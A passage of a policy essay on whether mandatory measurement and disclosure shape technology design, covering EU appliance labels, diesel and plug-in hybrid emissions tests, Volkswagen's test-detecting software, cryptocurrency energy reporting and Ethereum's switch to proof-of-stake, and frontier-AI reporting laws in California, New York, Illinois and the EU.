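Tumble driers are the most promising case of a label favouring another technical path. A conventional drier heats air with an electric element, while a heat-pump drier recovers heat from the moist air and needs roughly half the electricity. The European drier label of the 1990s set its A grade so high that in practice only a heat pump could reach it. The first heat-pump models came out later that decade and remained rare and expensive for years. Michel, Bush and Attali, in *How has the European White Goods market changed*,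 analysed sales of refrigerators, washing machines and driers from 2004 to 2015 and reported "big successes for a new technology", the heat-pump drier.

Manufacturers could not earn that grade by cutting an old design's energy use by a percent or two, so the drier label avoided the weakness of the washing-machine scale. But the label may not have caused the switch. Almost no driers earned the grade for about a decade, and by the time sales took off, Switzerland had decided to ban conventional driers from 2012. Subsidies and electricity prices may also have helped. The label probably made the better design easy to recognise and subsidise, a smaller contribution than creating it.

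The Commission's report attributes an estimated 27 percent of the energy savings from the EU's product rules across all appliances to labels, and most of the rest to minimum standards. The split depends on modelling, since the two policies have covered many of the same products at the same time. Manufacturers also mostly certify their own products, and the figures they declare are not entirely reliable. When national authorities had 265 products tested in laboratories, 43 percent fell short of their declared performance by more than the permitted margin of error. The authorities had picked products they suspected, so the share across the market is probably lower.

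## Can the way a test is written favour one technology?

What a test measures, and how, can matter more than the requirement to report the results. Diesel engines emit less carbon dioxide than petrol engines but more nitrogen oxides, so which engine looks better depends on which gas is measured.

A reported figure can mislead by omitting a harm or by misstating the harm it covers. European rules on cars and vacuum cleaners provide examples of both. Every case also involved a tax or limit, so these examples are better evidence of how a flawed measure can distort design than of what measurement does alone.

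### Diesel and the gases that the figure left out

A diesel car emits about 20 percent less carbon dioxide than a comparable petrol car but more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Diesels that met European standards in the early 2010s emitted three times as much nitrogen oxides as petrol cars, according to *Explaining the Adoption of Diesel Fuel Passenger Cars in Europe* (Linn, 2014). European governments labelled cars by their carbon dioxide emissions, and later based taxes and limits on them too. Nitrogen oxides had a separate, lenient limit. From 2000 a European diesel could emit 0.81 grams per mile, while the American standard adopted at about that time allowed an average of 0.07.

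Diesel's share of new European cars rose from under 10 percent in 1980 to about 50 percent in 2005. In the United States it stayed close to zero.

The carbon dioxide figure cannot have started diesel's rise. In Spain, diesel's share went from 12.8 percent in 1991 to 32.9 percent in 1995, three years before the carmakers' voluntary agreement, six years before the label and long before any binding limit on carbon dioxide. Volkswagen had introduced a much quieter and more reliable diesel engine in 1989, which its rivals soon copied. Governments also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, a policy that dated from the 1973 oil crisis and was meant to help hauliers and farmers. With the lower tax and better fuel economy, the average Spanish diesel went 63 percent farther on a euro of fuel than a petrol car.

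To separate these causes, Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2018) modelled the Spanish car market in *Fuel Taxation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* and recalculated diesel's share under different policies.

| Diesel's share of new cars in Spain (%) | 1991 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12.8 | 32.9 | 53.7 |
| Same tax on diesel as on petrol | 7.5 | 21.2 | 45.4 |
| Strict nitrogen oxide limit that only worsens fuel economy | 10.6 | 28.6 | 50.4 |
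| Strict limit that also adds €3,300 to the cost of each diesel | 7.8 | 23.8 | 44.9 |

The low fuel tax added about 8 percentage points to diesel's share in 2000, and the lenient limit added between 3 and 9. But neither explains much of the growth. Diesel's share rose by 40.9 points over the decade, and it would still have risen by 37.9 with equal taxes. Most of the growth seems to have come from the new engine and drivers' growing liking for it.

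The model probably understates policy's effect on car design because it takes the cars on sale as given. European manufacturers offered 42 diesel models in Spain in 1991 and 75 in 2000, and they might have developed fewer if diesel had looked less profitable. The results also depend on modelling choices. An earlier version of the work, *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (2015), attributed the spread of diesel to emissions policy and not to fuel taxes.

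The voluntary agreement of 1998 probably helped diesel spread, but its effect is harder to assess because it covered the whole continent at once and diesel was already spreading. Diesel made up about a quarter of new cars in western Europe in 1998 and about half in 2005. If each diesel emits 20 percent less than the petrol car it replaces, that shift cuts average emissions by about 5 percent without any improvement to either engine, so carmakers with a target to meet had a reason to sell more diesels. The agreement also went beyond measurement, because carmakers faced the threat of legislation.

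Car taxes provide clearer evidence. *Fiscal policy and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in the EU* (2015) covers 15 countries between 2001 and 2010, when many of them tied registration taxes more closely to carbon dioxide. On average, the tax on an extra 10 grams per kilometre rose from about €130 to €350. The change raised diesel's share by 6.5 percentage points and cut the average new car's emissions by 1.3 percent. Moving 6.5 percent of buyers to cars that emit 20 percent less would by itself cut emissions by about 1.3 percent. The study attributes only part of the cut to diesel, but this calculation suggests that buyers did little else in response. In Ireland, an extreme case, diesel's share rose from under a third to about 70 percent within three years after the country began taxing cars by carbon dioxide in 2008.

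Emissions limits also seem to have a strong effect. In Linn's simulations, a tighter carbon dioxide limit would change diesel's share a great deal, while equalising fuel prices across Europe would hardly change it in many countries. The EU's limit allowed heavier cars to emit more, which the campaign group T&E (2017) says also favoured diesels.

The carbon dioxide figure probably accounts for a modest part of diesel's rise, mostly after 1998 and where money depended on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured work would predict this distortion. A more accurate carbon dioxide test would not have prevented it, because diesels did emit less carbon dioxide. To prevent it, regulators would have had to count nitrogen oxides as well, or limit them as strictly for diesels as for petrol cars.

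The shift lasted for decades, but by 2024 diesel's share of new cars in the EU had fallen to about 12 percent, after a cheating scandal, stricter limits and driving bans in some cities.

### Better in the laboratory than on the road

The official figures also became less accurate about carbon dioxide itself. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares them with the fuel use that drivers log on a German website. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4 percent more on the road than in the official test, and the gap grew to 37 percent for cars registered in 2016. A review article, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, estimates the gap at about 40 percent for 2015.

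A gap of that size suggests that European cars improved much less than the official figures show. Officially, new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions fell 31 percent, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016. Adding 4 percent to the 2001 figure and 37 percent to the 2016 figure gives 177 and 162, a fall of only about 9 percent. German drivers who log their fuel may not be typical of Europe, but on this rough estimate more than two thirds of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests.

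Much of the gap arose legally. Regulators had developed the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, in the 1980s to measure air pollutants, not fuel use. It allowed gentle acceleration, an unrealistically light car and a "cold" start at 85°F (29°C), according to Gardner Business Media's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy*. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group that also published the work of Díaz and colleagues, concluded in *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) that manufacturers seemed to be using this leeway, but it was careful not to accuse them of wrongdoing.

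The test also gave engineers reasons to prefer some designs. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the 20-minute cycle, so a system that switches the engine off at red lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than it would for someone who drives mostly on motorways. Small turbocharged engines also performed well in the test because it rarely included the hard acceleration that makes them use much more fuel. These were real changes to the cars and saved some fuel on the road, but less than the official figures suggested.

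Manufacturers had more reason to exploit the test once taxes and limits depended on the result. An early ICCT estimate, also reported by Gardner Business Media, put the gap at 8 percent in 2001 and 21 percent about ten years later. If it then reached about 40 percent in 2015, it was growing roughly three times as fast as before. The estimates use different data, so the comparison is rough, but the faster growth came as binding limits approached and took effect.

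Drivers' habits are an unlikely explanation. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before* reports the researchers' view that manufacturers were increasingly tailoring their cars to the test. The gap's later fall supports this view. From September 2017 the EU phased in a new test with faster and more varied driving, and for cars registered in 2018 the gap on the German website was only about 8 percent, too large a change in two years to come from drivers' habits.

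According to the European Commission, new cars have also had to carry meters that record their fuel use since 2021, and national authorities have to check cars already on the road. Excluding plug-in hybrids, meter readings from about 8 million cars show a gap of 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. The website's figures for the same years were 11 to 12 percent, so its older figures may also have been too low.

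The official figures are still not a reliable guide to progress, even though the new test is more realistic. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28 percent, while their emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Nearly all the real improvement came from people buying electric cars. Excluding battery-electric and other zero-emission cars, the official average still fell by 16 percent, but road emissions fell by just 1 percent.

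### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen broke the law to pass a different test. In September 2015 the EPA accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls up when it detected a laboratory test. In normal driving the software turned them down, and nitrogen oxide emissions reached 10 to 40 times the American limit, according to Miravete (2015).

The cheating on nitrogen oxide emissions also saved fuel, because the controls for those emissions make a diesel less efficient. Miravete and colleagues cite evidence that making the cars comply with American rules cut their fuel efficiency by 6.8 percent on average. A carmaker under pressure to improve fuel economy therefore had a reason to keep the controls off as much as possible.

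Exhaust treatment makes this kind of cheating easier because it is an added control that software can turn down as soon as the test is over. Software cannot change a petrol engine into another type. The case is weak evidence about reporting duties, though, because Volkswagen could not legally sell cars in America that exceeded the limit, which gave it a much stronger reason to cheat than an embarrassing published figure would have.

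### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

A plug-in hybrid has both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, so its emissions depend on how often the owner does so. The official test cannot observe that and has to assume it. In simplified form, the official figure is

C = (1 − u) × E

Here E is what the car emits when it runs on its engine, and u is the "utility factor", the share of driving that regulators assume is electric. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and u is 0.8, the official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If the owner drives only 30 percent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 grams per kilometre.

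Fuel meters show that the assumption was far too generous. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 had an official average of 24 grams per kilometre but emitted 145 on the road, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which uses official data from 220,000 cars. The official average put them only 24 grams above battery-electric cars, but their road emissions were only 24 grams below the 169 emitted by petrol and diesel cars.

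Regulators assume that plug-in hybrids with a longer electric range are driven more on electricity. A bigger battery therefore lowers a car's official emissions figure even if the owner never plugs it in. T&E found that the average electric range of new plug-in hybrids rose by 25 percent between 2021 and 2023, yet their road emissions rose by 5 percent. Road emissions went from about 3.5 times the official figure to nearly five times. Manufacturers had other reasons to fit bigger batteries, since buyers like a longer range, but they also received credit under the test for emissions savings that did not occur.

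The credit is valuable because EU limits apply to the official average of each manufacturer's new cars. A manufacturer over its limit pays €95 per excess gram for every car it sells. If a tenth of its cars are plug-in hybrids, which is about their share of the European market, counting them at 24 grams instead of 145 lowers its average by about 12 grams. If the manufacturer would otherwise exceed its limit by at least that much, it saves about €1,150 on every car it sells, including ordinary petrol cars. Governments might have set looser limits if the official figures had been higher, so part of this saving may only offset a stricter limit. Even so, the low figure lets a car that keeps its combustion engine count almost as favourably as one without.

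The uncounted emissions are also large. The ICCT's calculation, as reported in electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), assumes that each car travels 240,000 kilometres in its lifetime. With a gap of 99 grams per kilometre and 840,000 new cars a year, that comes to

99 g × 240,000 × 840,000 ≈ 20 million tonnes

for each year's new cars, or about 100 million tonnes for those registered from 2021 to 2025.

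The EU first corrected the utility factor in 2025. A second correction was about to begin when the European Commission proposed, on 28 November 2026, to postpone it until 2030. The delay, which is not yet final, would cover cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. It would give manufacturers a new reason to build cars that just reach 80 kilometres, much as washing-machine makers aimed for the threshold of an energy grade. The Commission already has the meter readings it needs to correct the figure, but correcting it is difficult because carmakers have planned their products around the old one.

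### Testing vacuum cleaners without dust

From September 2014, every mains-powered vacuum cleaner sold in the EU had to carry an energy label. Manufacturers worked out the grade by testing the machine with its bag or bin empty. Dyson, a British company that sells bagless machines, went to court, arguing that testing empty machines misled buyers and favoured its competitors.

In a bagged vacuum cleaner, air passes through the wall of the bag, which filters out the dust. As dust clogs the pores, less air gets through and suction falls, so the owner has to clean for longer or the motor has to work harder. A bagless "cyclonic" machine spins the air so fast that the dust flies outwards and collects in a bin, away from the main airflow, so its suction should fall less as the bin fills. But spinning the air takes energy even when there is no dust in it, so a test with an empty machine measures the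 energy the cyclone uses but misses much of its benefit.

Suppose a bagged machine uses 30 watt-hours to clean a carpet with an empty bag and 40 with a half-full one, while a bagless machine uses 34 whether its bin is empty or half full. A test with an empty bag would rank the bagged machine first, even though the bagless machine would use less energy at home when the bag was half full. Dyson also argued that the test discouraged better design, because a manufacturer that prevented the loss of suction would get no credit for it.

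The Commission replied that only testing vacuum cleaners empty gave results that different laboratories could reproduce. This objection is serious because a realistic test is of little use for comparing products if two laboratories give the same machine different grades. Dyson answered that laboratories had already reproduced results with dust, and that the Commission itself allowed dust in a durability test for motors.

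Dyson lost in 2015 but won an appeal in 2017. In November 2018, the General Court of the European Union annulled the whole labelling regulation in *Dyson v Commission* (2018). The underlying law required information about energy consumption "during use", and the EU's highest court had held on appeal that this meant testing with the receptacle filled to some level. The General Court found that the Commission had exceeded its powers by not using such a test. It added that if no reliable test with dust existed, the Commission could have asked legislators to change the law.

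The court did not rule on whether the test treated bagless machines unfairly, because it had already annulled the regulation on other grounds. It also did not compare how much energy bagged and bagless machines use in homes. The evidence that the label changed the market is thin. Dyson says the label reduced its sales and made it spend more on research and development, but it had an interest in saying so, and it lost its claim for damages in 2021.

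The label is the closest of these cases to measurement alone, because it did not impose a tax or a limit. But a separate regulation, which applied from the same day in September 2014, capped the power of vacuum-cleaner motors at 1,600 watts, and at 900 from 2017. Manufacturers had to build less powerful machines with or without a label, so a fall in power use cannot be attributed to the label alone. The annulment took effect in January 2019 and ended energy labels for vacuum cleaners until the EU could write new rules, according to ProductIP's *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately* (2019). The cap on motor power stayed in force.

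## Did energy disclosure change how cryptocurrencies work?

A carmaker can redesign a car that scores badly, but nobody has that power over Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, because it runs on software that thousands of people have chosen to install. Ethereum, the second largest, changed its design in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent. But its developers had planned the change years earlier, and no law had required anyone to measure its electricity use.

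### Why mining uses so much electricity

A cryptocurrency is a shared record of payments, and its users must agree on who may add the next batch of payments, called a block. Under proof-of-work, Bitcoin's method, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the block and receives new coins, while the losers' electricity is wasted, as Popular Science's *Ethereum finally completed ‘The Merge’* explains. That electricity use protects the record, because an attacker would have to guess faster than all the honest miners combined to rewrite it. Under proof-of-stake, people deposit coins for the chance to add blocks, the software chooses among them, and anyone who cheats can lose the deposit. Ordinary computers can add the blocks, and an attacker needs a fortune in coins instead of a huge supply of electricity.

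Miners' electricity use depends mainly on how much they can earn. Bitcoin pays the winning miner 3.125 new coins about every ten minutes, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*. At $58,000 a coin, that is about $26 million a day, or $9.5 billion a year. If miners spend half of that on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they use 95 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the price of a coin doubles, they can afford twice as much electricity.

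More efficient machines don't lower total electricity use for long, because the software makes the puzzle harder when miners guess faster. If every miner bought machines that made twice as many guesses per kilowatt-hour, they would all be competing for the same reward with the same electricity bill. A mining company under pressure can change how it operates, by buying cleaner power or switching off when the grid is short, but changing the design that makes mining use so much electricity would require new rules for the whole network.

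### An emergency survey that lasted three weeks

In early 2024 the US government had only a rough estimate of how much electricity cryptocurrency miners used. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, estimated in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) that they used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the national total. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Rashida Tlaib, had been calling for mandatory disclosure since July 2022.

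On 24 January 2024 the head of EIA asked the White House budget office for emergency permission to survey cryptocurrency miners' electricity use without the public comment period that federal law normally requires. EIA feared that the rising price of bitcoin would set off a mining boom and strain local grids in extreme weather. Its evidence included a 50 percent price rise over a few months, according to The Block's *US to collect crypto miner energy use data following 'emergency' request*. The budget office agreed two days later but called the survey "experimental and provisional", as Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle* reports. EIA began collecting data on 5 February. The survey required 82 mining companies to report their electricity use monthly or risk fines or prosecution.

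Riot Platforms, a listed company that mines bitcoin in Texas, and a trade group called the Texas Blockchain Council sued on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency and that the answers would reveal confidential information. A federal judge halted the survey the next day, hours before Riot's answers were due (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). The judge found that the government's case for an emergency probably fell "far short" of what the law requires (Climate Litigation Database, *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*). EIA dropped the survey on 26 February. In a settlement on 1 March, it agreed to destroy all the answers and start again with public comment.

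The case was about procedure, and the judge did not rule that EIA lacked the power to survey miners. *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (Rowe, 2024) reports that Riot's lawyer said the company would welcome an ordinary survey, which she thought could take a year or longer. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University gave Rowe a good reason to hurry. He said that people who have built mines will want to keep running them, so a government considering controls should act before there are many more. The emergency survey was meant to save about a year, but almost three years later the government still does not have the data.

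EIA tried again later in 2024, holding a public session on a new cryptocurrency survey. Mining companies complained that it singled them out and asked EIA to cover all data centres. They also hoped a wider survey would show how easily mines can switch off when power is scarce, a service that can bring in 2 to 10 percent of a mine's revenue, according to Utility Dive. EIA seems never to have sent out the cryptocurrency survey.

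By 2026 the rapid growth of AI had made data centres the larger concern. The Energy Information Administration's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys in March, and in April the agency told Warren by letter that it planned to follow them with a mandatory national survey. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey, to run in 2027, of every data centre with a computing capacity of at least one megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open whether answering would be compulsory. It is also unclear whether cryptocurrency mines would count as data centres. EIA would publish only totals, so neighbours and investors could not use the survey to compare companies.

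Congress moved to charge miners before the survey could start. A law signed on 3 December 2026 makes large computing sites, including Bitcoin mines, pay the full cost of the power and grid equipment that serve them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026). Utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). These reports may be a better source than a questionnaire, since utilities already meter their customers and have less reason than miners to hide how much power is used.

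### Ethereum's long-planned switch

Vitalik Buterin, who conceived Ethereum, published a design for proof-of-stake in January 2014. Before the network started in July 2015, its public roadmap ended with a switch to proof-of-stake. That September, developers added the "difficulty bomb," code that would gradually make mining too slow to be practical. They postponed it several times because proof-of-stake was not ready, but each delay required a new version of the software, so mining would have become impractical if nobody had acted.

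Saving electricity was one of several reasons for Ethereum's plan to switch to proof-of-stake. Ethereum's original white paper predicted that the switch would reduce the number of new coins needed to pay for security. A later FAQ by Buterin listed electricity first, with a rough estimate that mining cost more than $1 million a day in power and equipment. It also mentioned a lower risk of control by a few large operators and the possibility of punishing attackers by taking their deposits. The FAQ treats electricity largely as an expense to the network, which developers would have had a reason to avoid even if all the power had come from wind farms.

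The energy estimates then in circulation were unofficial. The best known came from Digiconomist, a website run by the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries, who inferred electricity use from what miners earned. Beekhuizen (2021), in *Ethereum's energy usage will soon decrease by ~99.95%*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, acknowledged that no firm statistics existed. He took Digiconomist's figure for mining, equivalent to about 5,130 megawatts of continuous power. For proof-of-stake he counted the participants in a separate proof-of-stake chain, already running with real deposits, that Ethereum would later join. He assumed 100 watts for each home set-up, which was far more than his own machine used. With a similar allowance for large operators, the total came to 2.62 megawatts. The saving was therefore

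1 − (2.62 / 5,130) ≈ 0.9995

or about 99.95 percent. If Digiconomist's figure had been ten times too high, the saving would still have been 99.5 percent. An official survey could have replaced a rough number with an exact one, but the exact number would hardly have affected the choice. Better measurement matters more where the alternatives are close, as with two washing machines on either side of a grade threshold.

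The estimates probably had little to do with the choice of proof-of-stake, since the plan was older than Digiconomist's running totals, but they may have affected the timing. Beekhuizen's post appeared on 18 May 2021, six days after Tesla stopped accepting bitcoin because of the fossil fuels used in mining. Around then, developers also decided to make the switch before another major upgrade, which was meant to handle more payments. They said they did this because other ways of handling more payments had appeared, but bad publicity may have added urgency.

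Fear of regulation is also unlikely to explain Ethereum's plan to switch to proof-of-stake. In March 2022, a European Parliament committee voted down a clause that might have banned proof-of-work. The White House published a report on cryptocurrency and the climate on 8 September, a week before the switch, when the issue was getting a lot of attention in Washington, according to S&P Global. By then the proof-of-stake chain that Ethereum was about to join had been running for almost two years, so the threat of regulation could at most have sped up the last stage.

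Buyers do not seem to have paid extra for the cleaner design either. S&P Global reports no sudden change in the price of ether, Ethereum's coin, after the switch. That is weak evidence, because buyers knew the switch was coming and may have priced it in months earlier.

Ethereum has no owner, but it has a recognised group of developers, partly funded by the Ethereum Foundation, and users who are accustomed to installing their upgrades. The miners, who used nearly all the electricity, could not stop the switch from proof of work and lost their income overnight. Some kept a proof-of-work version of the network running, but most exchanges and users moved to the new one. The miners' losses were limited because most mined with graphics cards they could sell to gamers or use for other coins.

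### What European firms have to publish

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is the clearest example of a mandate to measure cryptocurrency energy use. The European Commission says it requires exchanges, brokers and other service providers to publish the climate and environmental effects of the method behind each coin they deal in. Anyone who draws up a coin's white paper, its formal prospectus, must disclose the same kind of information, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Service providers have had to publish this information on their websites since 30 December 2024. They must at least give each coin's annual energy use in kilowatt-hours, according to Zumo, which sells compliance services.

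For coins that use more than 500,000 kilowatt-hours a year, firms must disclose additional details, such as the share of renewable energy, the greenhouse-gas emissions and the energy used per transaction. Bitcoin uses an estimated 95 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly 190,000 times the threshold, so the threshold is not a realistic target for its miners.

The per-transaction figure can also mislead. Bitcoin's electricity use depends on the mining reward, and only slightly on how many payments fit in a block. If the network handled twice as many payments with the same electricity, the energy per transaction would halve. A developer could therefore improve the figure by fitting in more payments, without changing proof-of-work.

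MiCA is a weak way to change how cryptocurrencies are designed because most of the firms it covers neither use the electricity nor write the software. For example, Berenberg's *Sustainability indicators pursuant to Article 66 (5) MiCAR* (2026) lists energy figures for the coins the German bank deals in. Berenberg could stop offering a coin, but it could not redesign one. Car dealers who display fuel-economy labels cannot redesign cars either, but the manufacturers notice when sales fall. In a response to the draft standards, the Electronic Money Association (2024) and other industry groups argued that disclosure rules borrowed from traditional finance may not suit decentralised networks. These groups had an interest in lighter rules, but they were right that such a network has no obvious equivalent of a company's management.

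MiCA's disclosure duty cannot have caused Ethereum's switch to proof-of-stake, which came more than two years before exchanges had to publish anything. Cardano, another large network, did respond to the rules. It published figures that matched the draft standards before they took effect, according to CryptoSlate's *Cardano unveils eco-friendly metrics to meet Europe’s new MiCA rules*. It used about 705,000 kilowatt-hours a year, far less than Bitcoin. But Cardano had used a form of proof-of-stake since 2017, so it was promoting a design it already had.

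The disclosure requirement is also new. EU countries could let existing firms keep operating under national law until July 2026, so some have had to publish for only a few months. If MiCA does change a cryptocurrency's design, it will most likely be on a small network where one company writes most of the software and wants European exchanges to list its coin.

### Why Bitcoin still uses proof-of-work

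Volunteers and paid developers maintain Bitcoin's main software, but they cannot make anyone install a new version. A switch to proof-of-stake would work only if most exchanges, businesses and holders adopted it and agreed to call the result Bitcoin. From 2015 to 2017 these groups fought over a much smaller change, to the number of payments a block could hold, and the losing side left to form a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

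Bitcoin miners have more to lose from a switch than Ethereum miners did. Their chips do little except mine bitcoin and a few similar coins, so a switch would make them nearly worthless. Each new mine adds to the investment that depends on proof-of-work, a form of the increasing returns that can lock an industry into one technology. Many holders also prefer proof-of-work because they think proof-of-stake would give too much influence to people who already own a lot of coins, and that changing the rules under political pressure would damage Bitcoin's main attraction. More disclosure would not settle that argument, because neither side doubts that proof-of-work uses far more electricity. In 2022 Greenpeace USA and other environmental groups began a campaign for Bitcoin to change its code, but it still uses proof-of-work.

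If a mining company closes because of bad publicity, the network's electricity use doesn't stay lower for long. Suppose the company had 10 percent of the network's computing power. The same total reward now goes to the remaining 90 percent, so each remaining machine earns about 11 percent more. Miners then add machines until mining is no more profitable than before.

In 2021, China, then the largest mining country, cracked down on mining. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half within a few months but recovered by the end of the year. Many miners had moved to other countries, and the crackdown helped to build up mines in the United States, such as the one in Rockdale, Texas, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*. The ban did not change how Bitcoin worked.

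## What must AI developers measure and report today?

A handful of companies design the leading AI models, so a law can place the reporting duty on the people who choose the design. That is harder with Bitcoin, which nobody can redesign alone. As of December 2026, two such laws are in force, in California and the European Union. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's applies in stages from the same day. The three American laws make developers describe their tests and publish a summary of the results, but let them choose the tests. The European law requires developers to run evaluations and to reduce the risks they find, so it goes beyond measurement.

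### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations had to tell the government how it protected the model from theft and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do something harmful. The order did not limit what a model could do, and the results went only to the government.

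In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty ended too soon to tell whether it affected anyone's designs, but the states later copied its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 is the model for the other two. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the threshold and whose group has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. The threshold may miss important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of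 the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An incident counts only if the model contributed to it by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

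The law does not name any specific evaluation and, according to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), sets no particular standards for the disclosures. One company might test whether a model can help make a virus by asking it a hundred multiple-choice questions, and another might watch novices use it in a laboratory for weeks. Both could comply, but their results would not be comparable.

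Once a company has promised a test in its framework, however, it must run it or risk a fine of up to $1 million. A promise to hold back any model above a certain level of danger therefore works as a limit. But the company writes these promises itself and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one. The fine is small for these companies too, since even one with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

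Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the committee, legislators removed several provisions to meet opponents' objections, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports. Companies now send the state a confidential summary of those assessments, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If AI developers behave like the factories that Tomar studied, whose emissions fell only after publication, these confidential filings will do little by themselves.

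New York retreated further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban from developers' duties and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York also gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules, so reporting requirements could become stricter without a new law.

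Illinois added a check on whether companies tell the truth by requiring a yearly independent audit. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and the company must publish each report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor judges whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model is dangerous.

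New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not how dangerous the model is.

All three laws stay close to what the larger companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules, found that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies, which was also EPA's case for greenhouse-gas reporting.

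### Europe's duty to run tests

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

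A code of practice for the Act, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with the evaluation results and the reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. They must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

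Companies that follow the code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must decide in advance and may release a model only if it meets their criteria. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act therefore limits which models companies may offer as well as requiring measurements, although nobody yet knows how strict those limits will be. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

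| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates |
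| Must companies run evaluations? | Only those in their own framework | Same as California | Same as California, with a yearly outside audit | Yes |
| Who sees the results? | The public, in summary; only the state for internal use | Same as California | Same as California | The AI Office; the public, in summary, where necessary |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
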